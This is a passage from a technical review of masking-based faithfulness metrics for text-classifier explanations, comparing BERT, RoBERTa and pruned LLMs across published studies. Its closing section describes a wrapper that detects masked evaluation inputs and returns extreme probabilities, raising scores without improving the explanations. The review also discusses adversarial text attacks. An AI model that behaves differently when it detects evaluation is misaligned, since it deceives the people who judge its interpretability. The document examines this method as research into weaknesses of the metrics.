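|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | Adds them, with fairly even weights | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| f₂ | Adds them, with most weight on one | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| f₃ | Needs either input of each pair | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| f₄ | Needs both inputs of each pair | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst possible ranking for f₄ has a higher comprehensiveness score than the best possible ranking for f₃, so a researcher who compared the two models by this metric would prefer f₄ whatever the explanations contained.

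The limits of real models differ just as much. Edin and colleagues tried every order of the words in 339 very short Yelp reviews. The highest reachable AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT model fine-tuned on Yelp. An AOPC of 0.25 would therefore be close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. The limits also vary between reviews for the same model.

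On these grounds, Edin and colleagues question the conclusions of the eleven studies they found that compare models by AOPC. Some propose training methods or model designs meant to make explanations more faithful, and others examine how explanation methods behave in new settings. One of these studies is Hase and colleagues' comparison of standard and counterfactually trained models. Edin and colleagues did not rerun the eleven studies with a corrected score, so any of the conclusions may still be true, but the published scores can't establish them.

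### The same highlighted words in different models

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, used the same explanations for every model. They took six datasets in which people had marked the words that supported the correct answer, and trained logistic regression, a random forest, an LSTM and RoBERTa on each. They then deleted either the marked words or all the others.

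RoBERTa was the most accurate model, but in five of the six datasets the marked words were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or the random forest. Their comprehensiveness, however, was far higher for RoBERTa (between 0.3 and 0.5) than for the two simpler models. So whether the marked words seem to explain RoBERTa better or worse than they explain the simpler models depends on the metric.

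Human highlights are not an attribution of any model, and they may fit one model's reasoning better than another's. Still, the explanations were the same for every model, so all the variation in the scores came from the models.

### BERT and RoBERTa on four tasks

Crothers and colleagues compared BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four tasks, using integrated gradients to rank the tokens and the unknown-word token to replace them. Fidelity is one minus the average fraction of tokens, so higher is better. F1 is a measure of classification performance that combines precision and recall; here it is averaged over the classes. All figures are percentages:

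| Task | F1, BERT | F1, RoBERTa | Fidelity, BERT | Fidelity, RoBERTa | Never changes class, BERT | Never changes class, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 49.1 | 45.5 | 35.0 | 35.5 |
| Wikipedia Toxic Comments | 90.3 | 90.7 | 30.4 | 11.8 | 9.0 | 86.0 |
| Civil Comments | 83.6 | 83.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 | 88.0 | 94.0 |
| Climate-change tweets | 65.0 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 5.5 | 14.0 |

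The models classify about equally well on three of the tasks, but BERT's fidelity score on the Wikipedia comments is still more than twice RoBERTa's. This is probably because RoBERTa kept its original prediction for 86% of the comments no matter how many tokens were masked (last two columns), and each of these comments counts as fully masked.

The published figures make it possible to separate the inputs that changed class from those that never did. If u is the share that never changed, the average fraction masked among the rest is

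1 − fidelity / (1 − u)

On the Wikipedia comments, this gives the 67% for BERT and 16% for RoBERTa mentioned earlier, so the order of the models reverses. The results for all four tasks are:

| Task | Masked before a change, BERT | Masked before a change, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 24% | 29% |
| Wikipedia Toxic Comments | 67% | 16% |
| Civil Comments | 14% | 17% |
| Climate-change tweets | 28% | 16% |

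Crothers and colleagues don't report these percentages, which are calculated from their published table. The percentages aren't a fair basis for favouring RoBERTa, because the two groups contain different inputs. The study used 1,600 inputs for eight combinations of model and task, or about 200 each. On the Wikipedia comments, BERT's average therefore covers about 182 comments and RoBERTa's only about 28, which may be the easiest ones to change.

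BERT's higher fidelity is less impressive because it came from classifying rows of unknown-word tokens as toxic. About nine in ten comments in the dataset are harmless, and BERT changed its prediction for 91% of its sample, so it must have switched to "toxic" on most of the harmless comments once enough words were masked.

With 200 inputs per model, some of the smaller gaps, such as the 3.6-point difference on SST-2, could easily be chance. Crothers and colleagues conclude that masking scores are useful for comparing explanations of one model but not for comparing the interpretability of different models. They also reject Yoo and Qi's interpretation of the gap between BERT and RoBERTa, and attribute the gap to how each model happens to respond to masked text.

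### Random seeds and untrained classifiers

Crothers and colleagues also state that masking scores change dramatically when the same model is trained from a different random starting point. They cite *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, but that study measured something else.

The study fine-tuned four models on four datasets and trained each combination twice. The two versions started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random starting values of the layers added on top. They made the same prediction for between 88% and 98% of texts. For those texts, the study listed the top quarter of the tokens in each version's explanation, then divided the number of tokens in both lists by the number in at least one. This overlap score is 1 for identical lists and 0.5 when the lists share two-thirds of their tokens. Over the 16 pairs of models, the score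 averaged 0.56 for integrated gradients, 0.65 for KernelSHAP and 0.68 for plain gradients.

Some individual explanations had little in common. For example, both versions of one classifier gave a positive label to a sentence that calls a film "a deftly wrought suspense yarn". In one version, the top tokens were "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring" and "movie". In the other, they were "heart", "suspense", "at", "yarn" and the two pieces of "deftly".

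This shows that attributions depend on the seed. It doesn't show how much masking scores depend on it, because the study gives scores for only one of the two trained versions. Two different rankings could each be faithful to their own model and score equally well. Edin and colleagues say that scores need correcting even between models that differ only in their seed, but they didn't test such models. Scores plausibly vary with the seed, particularly since a model's response to unfamiliar text can depend on it, but these papers provide only indirect evidence.

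The study does provide scores for different models. The following table gives the average percentage of tokens that had to be masked, in KernelSHAP's order, before the prediction changed (lower is better):

| Dataset | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial headlines | 60 | 54 | 52 | 43 |
| SST-2 | 22 | 25 | 30 | 27 |
| IMDB | 10 | 19 | 11 | 13 |
| Biographies | 15 | 15 | 15 | 14 |

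DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa are smaller models trained to imitate BERT and RoBERTa. On each dataset, the four models' accuracies are within four percentage points of each other. BERT has the worst score on headlines and the best on SST-2 and IMDB, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the score measures how interpretable a kind of model is.

The study also tested classifiers whose top layers still had their random starting values. When sorting the biographies into 28 professions, these classifiers were right at most 3% of the time, compared with 86% for the trained ones. Yet they needed only 7% to 11% of tokens masked in KernelSHAP's order, a better score than the trained models' 14% to 15%. If a better score meant a more interpretable model, training would have made the classifiers harder to interpret.

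Another possible explanation is that the untrained classifiers' predictions were easy to change however the tokens were ranked. Masking tokens in random order changed their predictions after 21% to 32% of tokens, compared with 49% to 56% for the trained classifiers. Relative to the random ranking for the same model, KernelSHAP did slightly better on the trained classifiers in all four cases. A random baseline for each model therefore reveals an error that is not visible in the raw scores, but it doesn't measure the best score that each model allows.

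The study treats the good scores on untrained classifiers as a failure of the explanation methods, which seems too harsh. An untrained classifier still computes predictions from texts, and a faithful explanation of that computation should score better than a random one.

### Normalised AOPC

To make scores comparable, Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each one to the score limits of the model and input:

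normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

Because of a misprint, the main formula in their paper subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would put every score between −1 and 0. The formula given here is the correct form, from the paper's algorithm. For comprehensiveness, 1 is the best possible score and 0 the worst, and for sufficiency 0 is the best and 1 the worst. The correct attributions of f₁ and f₂ both get a normalised comprehensiveness of 1, as they should.

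The limits are hard to find. The exact version of the method tries every order in which n tokens can be masked, and there are n! orders, or about 479 million for 12 tokens. An exact search can use far fewer model runs, because the model's output depends only on which tokens are masked, not on the order of masking. A text has only 2ⁿ masked versions, or 4,096 for 12 tokens, and a program can store the output for each and combine them. But this number doubles with every additional token, so it soon becomes unmanageable.

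For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which keeps only the most promising orders at each step:

1. Mask each token by itself and record the drop in output.
2. Keep the B orders with the highest total drop so far. B is called the beam size.
3. Extend each of these orders by every token not yet masked, and again keep the best B.
4. Continue until all the tokens are masked, and take the highest AOPC found as the upper limit.
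5. Repeat the search, keeping the lowest totals, to find the lower limit.

This takes about B × n² model runs for a beam size of B and a text of n tokens. With a beam size of 5, a text of 100 tokens needs about 50,000 runs, which took around a minute for BERT on an A100 GPU. A text of 512 tokens, the longest that BERT accepts, took about ten minutes. Researchers need to calculate the limits only once for each model and input, and can then reuse them for any number of explanation methods.

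A beam that is too small can miss the limits. In f₃, masking any single input has no effect, so a search with a beam size of 1 chooses its first input arbitrarily. If it starts with x₃, it will choose x₄ next because that produces an immediate drop of 0.3, and it will finish with an AOPC of 0.40, although the true upper limit is 0.60. With 0.40 as the upper limit, an explanation with the best ranking would get a normalised score above 1.

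Edin and colleagues choose the beam size by doubling it until the limits stop changing. A beam size of 5 was enough for four of their five datasets, but AG-News needed 1,000, although its articles have a median length of 37 words. With that beam size, a 37-word article takes about 1.4 million runs, roughly as many as a 512-token text with a beam size of 5. Edin and colleagues speculate that the AG-News models respond only when several words are removed together, as f₃ does, but haven't tested this.

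### How much normalising changes the rankings

Edin and colleagues applied beam search to eight explanation methods and twelve public models based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the order before and after normalising. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, 0 means half of all pairs have changed places, and −1 means the order is reversed.

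| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Explanation methods, comprehensiveness | Explanation methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalising usually changes the order of models more than the order of explanation methods. The largest change is on AG-News, where more than a third of the pairs of models swapped places (a correlation of 0.25). For sufficiency on SNLI, normalising changed the order of the explanation methods but not the order of the models, contrary to Edin and colleagues' claim that the pattern holds for every dataset.

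The coefficients for models on AG-News and SNLI also rest on few comparisons. With one model per architecture, each dataset has at most four models and so six pairs. Swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of four lowers the correlation by a third.

Normalising can change the ranking of explanation methods even on a single model, because it gives more weight to inputs whose limits are close together. On SNLI, about one in ten pairs of methods swapped order on comprehensiveness.

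The effect was stronger on short texts. Edin and colleagues suggest that a model uses only a few words of a long text, so most masking steps don't change the score any further. The best comprehensiveness then approaches the full drop and the best sufficiency approaches zero, whichever model is tested.

### Normalising by the empty input

Carton and colleagues had proposed a much cheaper correction in 2020. They run the model on an empty input and call the resulting drop in probability the null difference:

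null difference = p(x) − p(empty input)

One correction divides comprehensiveness by the null difference, rescales sufficiency correspondingly, and limits both scores to between 0 and 1. This takes only one additional model run per input. Zhao and Aletras use the same correction in their soft metrics, with zero vectors in place of the empty input, and say it allows fairer comparisons between models and tasks.

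The correction accounts for differences in models' original confidence and in their predictions when they have no information. For example, a model with a null difference of 0.4 can't reach a comprehensiveness of 0.8 by losing its evidence, so the correction divides its score by 0.4. The correction can't account for how many words a model uses or how it combines them. All four toy models output 1.0 for the full input and 0 for the empty one, so their null differences are all 1 and the correction doesn't change their scores. The perfect explanations of f₁ and f₂ still score 0.75 and 0.90.

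### What normalising does not fix

Normalised AOPC removes differences in the range of possible scores. But the ranking with the highest score isn't always the most accurate one. As noted earlier, f₃ and f₄ have the same Shapley values, 0.35 for x₁ and x₂ and 0.15 for x₃ and x₄. Masking the inputs in this order gives the following scores:

| Model | Comprehensiveness | Normalised | Sufficiency | Normalised |
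|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₃ | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| f₄ | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.00 |

f₄ scores better than f₃ on raw comprehensiveness but worse on normalised comprehensiveness. It scores better again on normalised sufficiency, where lower is better. The attributions are the same throughout and are correct by the Shapley definition. For f₄, the highest-scoring order puts x₃ ahead of x₂, although the Shapley value of x₂ is more than twice that of x₃. The remaining differences between the two models come from how AOPC treats interactions between inputs, which rescaling can't change.

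Normalising also doesn't make masked text any more familiar to the model. The score limits come from the model's outputs on masked text, and the search picks the orders with the most extreme results. Erratic probabilities for rows of mask tokens therefore affect the limits as well as the score. Crothers and colleagues advise against comparing models that may respond inconsistently to partly masked text, and their advice still applies after normalising. The comparison is safer if both models have learned to handle missing words, for instance through masked fine-tuning.

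Normalisation also magnifies small differences in AOPC when the limits are close together. If they are 0.02 apart, a change of 0.01 in the AOPC moves the normalised score by 0.5. Inputs with such close limits can strongly influence an average even though masking hardly affects the model's output on them.

Large differences between models can remain after normalising, and their cause is uncertain. Edin and colleagues tested DecompX, which traces each token's contribution through all the layers of a transformer, on Yelp reviews. Its normalised comprehensiveness was 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both fine-tuned on IMDB. The other explanation methods also did better on the BERT model. This evidence is more careful than Yoo and Qi's and is consistent with it.

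Edin and colleagues suggest that the RoBERTa model may not fit the assumptions of current explanation methods, such as that words contribute independently. It may also respond less predictably to mask tokens. The scores don't distinguish between these possible causes. The comparison also includes only one trained model of each kind, so the difference may not apply to BERT and RoBERTa in general.

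### Pruned language models

Researchers still compare models without normalisation. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) examines how pruning affects explanations of language models. Pruning here means making a model smaller by removing attention layers, the parts that pass information between tokens. The paper covers eight datasets and five models with four to eight billion parameters. It removes up to 16 attention layers one at a time, starting with those that change their input least, and tests LIME and KernelSHAP explanations at every stage.

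The study reports comprehensiveness and sufficiency, along with their change relative to the unpruned model. It doesn't calculate each model's score limits, although two of its authors also worked on normalised AOPC, which Edin and colleagues published in July 2025. Dividing by the unpruned model's score doesn't make the models comparable, because the pruned model may have different limits.

The study concludes that pruning makes explanations less faithful. It counts this finding as holding in all 16 combinations of dataset and explanation method for Mistral 7B and both Qwen-3 models, but in only 11 for Llama-2 and 8 for Llama-3. A selection of its results for LIME shows how differently the scores can move:

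| Model and dataset | Layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, BoolQ | 0 | 86.6% | 0.603 | 0.211 |
| Qwen-3 8B, BoolQ | 12 | 81.1% | 0.410 | 0.387 |
| Mistral 7B, BoolQ | 0 | 83.6% | 0.344 | 0.145 |
| Mistral 7B, BoolQ | 16 | 50.1% | −0.003 | 0.053 |
| Llama-3 8B, SST-2 | 0 | 77.6% | 0.105 | 0.097 |
| Llama-3 8B, SST-2 | 16 | 49.1% | 0.238 | 0.248 |

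The study acknowledges that part of the decline may come from lower confidence, since a less confident model has less probability to lose. This would lower both scores, as happened with Mistral on BoolQ, although a lower sufficiency score counts as an improvement. After losing 16 layers, Mistral answered only half of the yes/no questions correctly, and its confidence hardly changed when LIME's top tokens were removed. If the model no longer uses the question, no ranking of the tokens can score well, so a low score isn't evidence against LIME.

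Lower confidence can't fully explain the results for Qwen-3 on BoolQ, where comprehensiveness fell and sufficiency rose, both changes for the worse. LIME may have become less faithful, or the pruned model may have started to use more of the text. The scores for f₁ are worse than those for f₂ in the same way because f₁ uses more inputs, even though both explanations are perfect.

With Llama-3 on SST-2, comprehensiveness more than doubled while accuracy fell to chance. Ranking models by comprehensiveness would therefore rate the version that can no longer do the task as more interpretable.

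The scores can also jump with little change in accuracy. Removing one layer from Llama-3 reduced its comprehensiveness on BoolQ from 0.384 to 0.088, but removing four left it at 0.342. Accuracy stayed at about 82% throughout. It seems unlikely that removing one layer changed the model's reasoning and removing three more restored it. The jump may instead come from an unstable response to masked prompts or from noise in the explanations. To limit computing time, the study fitted LIME on only three altered copies per input token, though it averaged the results over three seeds.

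Normalised AOPC would have required a great deal of computation here. The study tests 17 versions of each of five models on 200 inputs from each of eight datasets, which makes 136,000 combinations of model and input. For prompts of 100 tokens, a beam size of 5 would require about 50,000 runs per combination, or almost seven billion runs. The study had already used more than 6,000 hours of GPU time. Carton and colleagues' null difference would need only one additional run per combination. It would measure how much of the decline comes from the model's output depending less on the input, though not whether a pruned model uses more words than before.

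## Comparing tasks, and when resistance to masking is desirable

Researchers who compare masking scores across tasks usually change the model along with the texts, because each task needs its own classifier. Such comparisons therefore have all the problems of comparisons between models. Tasks also differ in whether a good model should change its answer when words disappear.

### Whether removing words should change the right answer

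In the Wikipedia comments that Crothers and colleagues used, 90.84% of the validation set is harmless and the rest is toxic. Removing the insult from a toxic comment usually makes it harmless, so a good classifier should change its prediction. But a harmless comment almost never becomes toxic when words are removed, so a model that correctly keeps classifying it as harmless gets the worst possible fidelity score.

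The two classes differ because a toxic comment contains something that makes it toxic, while a harmless comment only lacks such a thing. Carton and colleagues call this "evidence through absence". In their set of Wikipedia comments, annotators highlighted an average of 35% of the words in personal attacks and less than 5% in other comments. They highlighted nothing in "makes sense . have a good one .", and the model predicted "no attack" for both this comment and an empty input. The empty explanation therefore got a sufficiency of 0.971, on a scale where 1 is best, and a comprehensiveness of 0.

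Other tasks raise the same question:

| Task | What happens to the right answer when the supporting words are missing |
|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | Often neither class is clearly right, though removing "not" can reverse the answer |
| Toxicity of a comment | Toxic comments become harmless, and harmless ones stay harmless |
| Topic of a news story | Usually nothing, because other words indicate the same topic |
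| Checking a claim against a passage | The claim can't be checked, but the model may have to choose between "supports" and "refutes" |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Entailment or contradiction often becomes neutral |

In these cases, a model's confidence should drop more often than its predicted class should change. When masking removes a sentiment model's evidence and leaves it near 50%, small, arbitrary differences determine whether its prediction flips.

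### The class a model predicts for an empty input

If a model predicts a different class for fully masked text than for the original, its prediction must change by the last masking step. Otherwise, it changes only if the model predicts another class for some partly masked version.

RoBERTa kept its prediction for 86% of the Wikipedia comments and BERT for 9%. These figures are close to the shares of harmless and toxic comments, as one would expect if RoBERTa classifies fully masked text as harmless and BERT classifies it as toxic. Crothers and colleagues don't report how the models classify fully masked text, but if this inference is right, it explains much of the gap in fidelity.

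Averages can hide the same effect when the classes are balanced. On SST-2, 35% of BERT's predictions never changed. If the model gives every fully masked sentence the same class, the unchanged predictions were all for that class and make up about 70% of its predictions. Every prediction of the other class would have flipped eventually. The average fidelity of 49.1% would then describe neither class well.

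Class balance and the number of classes also affect comprehensiveness. Suppose a model is 99% sure of its prediction and, without any evidence, gives each class a probability equal to its share of the data:

| Original prediction | Probability without evidence | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| One of two equally common classes | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| One of four equally common classes | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| One of 28 equally common classes | 0.04 | 0.95 |
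| "Harmless", where 91% of texts are harmless | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| "Toxic", where 9% of texts are toxic | 0.09 | 0.90 |

A comprehensiveness of 0.45 would be nearly the full drop for a balanced two-class task but less than half of the full drop for the task with 28 classes. For the comment task, average comprehensiveness depends heavily on how many toxic comments are in the sample.

Researchers should therefore report scores separately for each predicted class. Carton and colleagues did this for RoBERTa and found that the comprehensiveness of human highlights differed greatly between classes on three datasets, even though the highlights were about equally long in each class. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, removing the evidence affected "refutes" more than "supports". This gap evened out when Carton and colleagues divided the scores by the null difference, the drop caused by an empty input,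 so it came from the model's preference for one class. Film reviews and the reading-comprehension dataset MultiRC still showed a gap after this correction.

The class balance of the data doesn't reliably show which class a model will predict for an empty input. The three classes of e-SNLI are equally common, but Carton and colleagues' model strongly favoured "neutral". The only way to find out is to run the model on an empty input, using the same replacement function as the metric.

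### Masking as an adversarial attack

An adversarial attack alters an input so that the model's prediction changes but the true class does not. Crothers and colleagues argue that masking words until the prediction changes is such an attack whenever the true class stays the same.

One example is an AG News story about Venezuela preparing for a vote on whether to recall President Chávez. A BERT classifier labelled it world news. An attack that replaced "vote" with "election" changed the label to business news, and so did replacing "vote" with the unknown-word token. The story is about world politics in all three versions, so both changes made the model misclassify it.

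A decision-flip score counts the masked version as a success because masking one token was enough to change the prediction. The explanation identified a word the prediction depended on, but the prediction should not have depended so much on that word. The flip can therefore be good evidence for an explanation method when comparing methods on this classifier, and a sign of weakness in the classifier when comparing classifiers.

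Some attacks begin with a masking test. As Yoo and Qi describe, TextFooler ranks words by how much the model's confidence falls when each is deleted, then replaces them with similar words in that order. It also checks that the new text is close in meaning to the old one. Masking doesn't include this check and can change the right answer, for example by removing "not", so whether it counts as an attack has to be decided for each input.

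Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, use attacks to test explanations without scoring masked text. They explain the original text and the attacked text, which the model puts in different classes, and measure how far apart the two rankings are:

d = 1 − (τ + 1)/2

Here τ is a rank correlation that works for texts with different numbers of tokens. The distance d is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for reversed ones. Manna and Sett argue that the model's reasoning must differ between the two texts, so a faithful explanation must differ too. They call this a necessary but not sufficient condition for faithfulness.

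However, a model could base both predictions mainly on the same position in the text, such as "vote" in one version and "election" in the other. A faithful ranking might then hardly change. Two random rankings would be 0.5 apart on average and would score better, so this test also needs a random baseline.

### Adversarial training

Developers often use adversarial training to defend a model against attacks, adding attacked texts with their correct labels to the training data. Yoo and Qi found that this could raise AOPC and concluded that it could improve interpretability. Crothers and colleagues tested this on a larger scale with four attacks: DeepWordBug, which changes characters; TextFooler; a genetic algorithm that replaces words; and HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose its changes.

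For models without adversarial training, fidelity was higher on successful attacks than on ordinary texts in 29 of the 32 combinations of model, dataset and attack. For BERT on the Wikipedia comments, it was 30.4% on ordinary texts and between 70.3% and 79.3% on successful attacks. The three exceptions all involved RoBERTa on climate-change tweets.

The explanation method and the models were the same for both kinds of text, so the rise comes from the texts. An attack changes as few words as possible, so the new prediction depends on those words. Integrated gradients ranks them highly, and masking them often restores the original prediction. Crothers and colleagues suggest using fidelity to study how attacks work.

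They then trained 32 new models, one for each combination, on equal numbers of original and attacked texts. The table shows fidelity on ordinary texts before and after this training. Each range covers the four attacks, and all figures are percentages:

| Dataset | BERT before | BERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 49.1 | 45.4–49.9 | 45.5 | 42.0–49.2 |
| Climate-change tweets | 67.8 | 65.8–69.4 | 72.2 | 68.8–72.4 |
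| Wikipedia Toxic Comments | 30.4 | 41.2–64.3 | 11.8 | 28.0–61.3 |
| Civil Comments | 10.3 | 32.1–80.5 | 5.0 | 60.3–86.9 |

Crothers and colleagues conclude that adversarial training has no consistent effect across datasets, but on the two sets of comments, fidelity rose for all 16 models, by between 10.8 and 81.9 points. On SST-2 and the tweets, it rose for seven models and fell for nine, with no change larger than 3.7 points.

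A change in how the models classify heavily masked text could explain the large increases. If most of the attacked comments were toxic ones disguised as harmless, the new models may have learned to associate strange-looking text with toxicity. They would then classify harmless comments as toxic when masking fills them with unknown-word tokens, which raises fidelity. Scores split by predicted class would help test this, but the study doesn't report them.

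After adversarial training, fidelity on attacked texts also rose in some combinations (13) and fell in others (19). For BERT on Civil Comments, it ranged from 8.9% to 80.7% depending on the attack.

Yoo and Qi's own results also depend on the attack. Training with their main attack, which replaces words with near-synonyms, raised AOPC for both BERT and RoBERTa on all three review datasets. BERT's score on IMDB rose by about three points, but RoBERTa's scores stayed near zero. When a language model chose the replacement words instead, AOPC rose in only one of the six model-dataset pairs.

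Neither study shows whether the explanations became more faithful, because adversarial training produces a different model with its own score limits and response to masked text. Crothers and colleagues did not repeat Yoo and Qi's experiment exactly, since the two studies used different explanation methods, replacement functions and scores, but their results do show that a higher masking score is not a general benefit of adversarial training.

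Li, He and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence that robustness can help in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*. They trained BERT to keep its predictions stable under small changes to the numbers that represent the words, and trained its attention to match integrated gradients. On SST, normalised comprehensiveness rose from 0.25 to 0.52 for DeepLift but only from 0.19 to 0.22 for random rankings, so DeepLift's advantage over chance grew. Without the robustness training, DeepLift scored only 0.17.

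The comprehensiveness of attention weights fell on all three sets of Amazon reviews, although the paper's abstract states that the improvement was universal. On grocery reviews it dropped from 0.31 to 0.14, slightly below the random baseline of 0.15. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that outside image classification, adversarial training can reduce the fidelity of explanations. The claim that adversarial training improves interpretability is therefore unproven for text, and the direction of the effect may depend on the dataset, the attack and the explanation method.

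### Text length, cut-offs and redundant evidence

Text length affects scores even when the explanation is perfect. Imagine a model whose output is 1 for the full text and falls by 0.2 for each of five important words that it loses. It ignores all other words, and its prediction changes when the output falls below 0.5. A perfect ranking puts the five words first and gets these scores:

| Score | Text of 10 words | Text of 100 words |
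|---|---|---|
| AOPC, one word at a time (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Comprehensiveness, five ERASER bins (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| AOPC, lowest-ranked words first (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Fraction of tokens (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.03 |

The model and the number of important words are the same in both columns. The five-bin score has the largest absolute difference between columns because most of its bins cover only one or two words of the short text. Rescaling the AOPC scores to their limits would remove the difference for this model, but it wouldn't show whether masking should change the answer on a given task.

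Masking a fixed number of words creates the opposite bias. The ten words that Yoo and Qi deleted are only about 4% of an average IMDB review but a much larger share of a Rotten Tomatoes review. BERT's far higher AOPC on Rotten Tomatoes is therefore not evidence that LIME explains that task better.

The dataset-specific cut-offs that Zaman and Belinkov criticise can differ widely when researchers base them on human highlights. In the data that Carton and colleagues used, highlights cover 34.6% of the average SST sentence but only 11.3% of the average full-length film review. Using the same percentages for every dataset removes this difference, but not the effect of length shown in the table.

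Tasks also differ in how often their texts repeat the evidence. Carton and colleagues removed random shares of the highlighted words and measured how the scores changed. Sufficiency fell slowly on three single-text classification tasks, which suggests that many of the highlighted words repeated the same evidence or were irrelevant. It fell faster on three tasks that pair a text with a claim, question or second sentence. In MultiRC, for example, the answer usually depends on several sentences together. Normalised comprehensiveness was generally higher on the paired tasks, as expected if losing part of the evidence makes the rest less useful. With only six datasets, however, Carton and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the instructions given to annotators.

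### Text from a new domain

One way to change the texts without changing the model is to test the model on a related dataset. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained BERT on each of six review datasets and tested it on reviews from the same dataset and from two others. For example, they trained a model on Yelp's restaurant reviews and tested it on film reviews from SST and IMDB. The film reviews are complete texts written by people, so they are unfamiliar in a different way from masked texts.

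Chrysostomou and Aletras expected explanations to become less faithful on new domains, but many scores rose. Across five explanation methods and 12 pairs of training and test sets, normalised comprehensiveness was higher on the new domain in 41 of 60 cases. The random baseline also rose in 10 of the 12 pairs. The results for DeepLift on the Yelp model show why that matters:

| Test set | Average length in tokens | DeepLift | Random ranking | Difference |
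|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (same domain) | 153 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| SST | 17 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| IMDB | 247 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

DeepLift's advantage over a random ranking is the same on all three datasets, although it seems to work better on film reviews. Subtracting the random baseline in all 60 cases reverses the overall result. Based on the published two-decimal figures, the advantage over a random ranking is larger on the new domain in 21 cases, smaller in 31 and equal in eight.

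Chrysostomou and Aletras call the raw increases misleading. They recommend using an explanation method on a new domain only if it beats the random baseline, which some methods failed to do. For the model trained on musical instrument reviews and tested on grocery reviews, random rankings had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.25 for DeepLift and 0.22 for attention.

They also suggest that a larger advantage over the random baseline means a more faithful explanation. This is reasonable when comparing methods on the same test set, but less safe across test sets. Score limits also vary between inputs, so an advantage of 0.04 may be a large share of the possible improvement on one dataset and a small share on another. Chrysostomou and Aletras normalised their scores by the model's output on a blank input, but this doesn't remove the problem. Edin and colleagues list the study among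 the eleven they question.

The study therefore can't show whether explanations become more or less faithful on a new domain. Its comparison of explanation methods within each test set is more reliable. Attention scaled by its gradient had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency on all 18 test sets, including the 12 from new domains.

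## How scores can rise without better explanations

A masking score depends on how a model responds to texts with missing words, which are unlike the texts its users send. Hsia and colleagues used this to raise a model's comprehensiveness score on film reviews from 0.18 to 0.89, while its predictions on ordinary reviews and the explanations of those predictions stayed almost the same.

### A wrapper that recognises masked text

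Their method puts a wrapper around a finished classifier. Inside the wrapper, a second model called the case detector examines each incoming text, and the response depends on what it finds:

- For an ordinary text, the wrapper returns the original classifier's probabilities.
- For a text reduced to the words of an explanation, it returns 100% for the class that they explained.
- For a text that lacks those words, it returns 0% for that class.

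With two classes, the detector has to distinguish five cases: ordinary text and four kinds of masked text, two for each class. Hsia and colleagues trained a separate BERT detector for each dataset and explanation method, using ordinary texts and their masked versions.

Suppose the classifier gives a 70% probability that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive, and the explanation consists of "like" and "acting is great". Removing these words lowers the probability to 40%, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper detects that "I this movie. The" is a positive review with its explanation removed and returns 0%, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the maximum for this review.

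With the sign of sufficiency reversed so that higher is better, the two scores sum to p(Tₖ alone) − p(x without Tₖ), which can't exceed 1 because both terms are probabilities. A wrapper with a perfect detector reaches this limit by raising p(Tₖ alone) to 1 and lowering p(x without Tₖ) to 0.

These are the comprehensiveness scores when the top 10% of tokens are removed:

| Explanation method | Film reviews, before | Film reviews, after | BoolQ, before | BoolQ, after |
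|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random ranking | – | – | 0.01 | 0.65 |

For LIME on BoolQ, the sum of the two scores rose from 0.16 to 1.00. After wrapping, random rankings scored 0.65 on BoolQ, compared with 0.09 for the best real method before wrapping. On MultiRC, the corresponding scores were 0.75 and 0.31.

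The table omits random rankings for film reviews because the published figures appear to be copied from those for BoolQ. They include a sufficiency of 0.12, which is impossible for a model that starts about 99% confident. A chart in the paper suggests that the random baseline for film reviews is about 0.05, not the 0.01 quoted earlier, but LIME's 0.38 is still well above that.

Even a mediocre detector can raise the score. Hsia and colleagues report that the detector for attention on Evidence Inference, a set of questions about medical trials, was right only 78.6% of the time, but comprehensiveness rose from 0.13 to 0.61. On average, the detectors recognised 99% of ordinary texts, and their mistakes lowered classification performance by at most 1.5 points.

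The claim that explanations stay the same is simplest for attention weights, because they come from one run on the unmasked text. LIME runs the model on masked copies of the text, so rerunning it on the wrapped model could produce a different explanation.

### What the wrapper means for honest use

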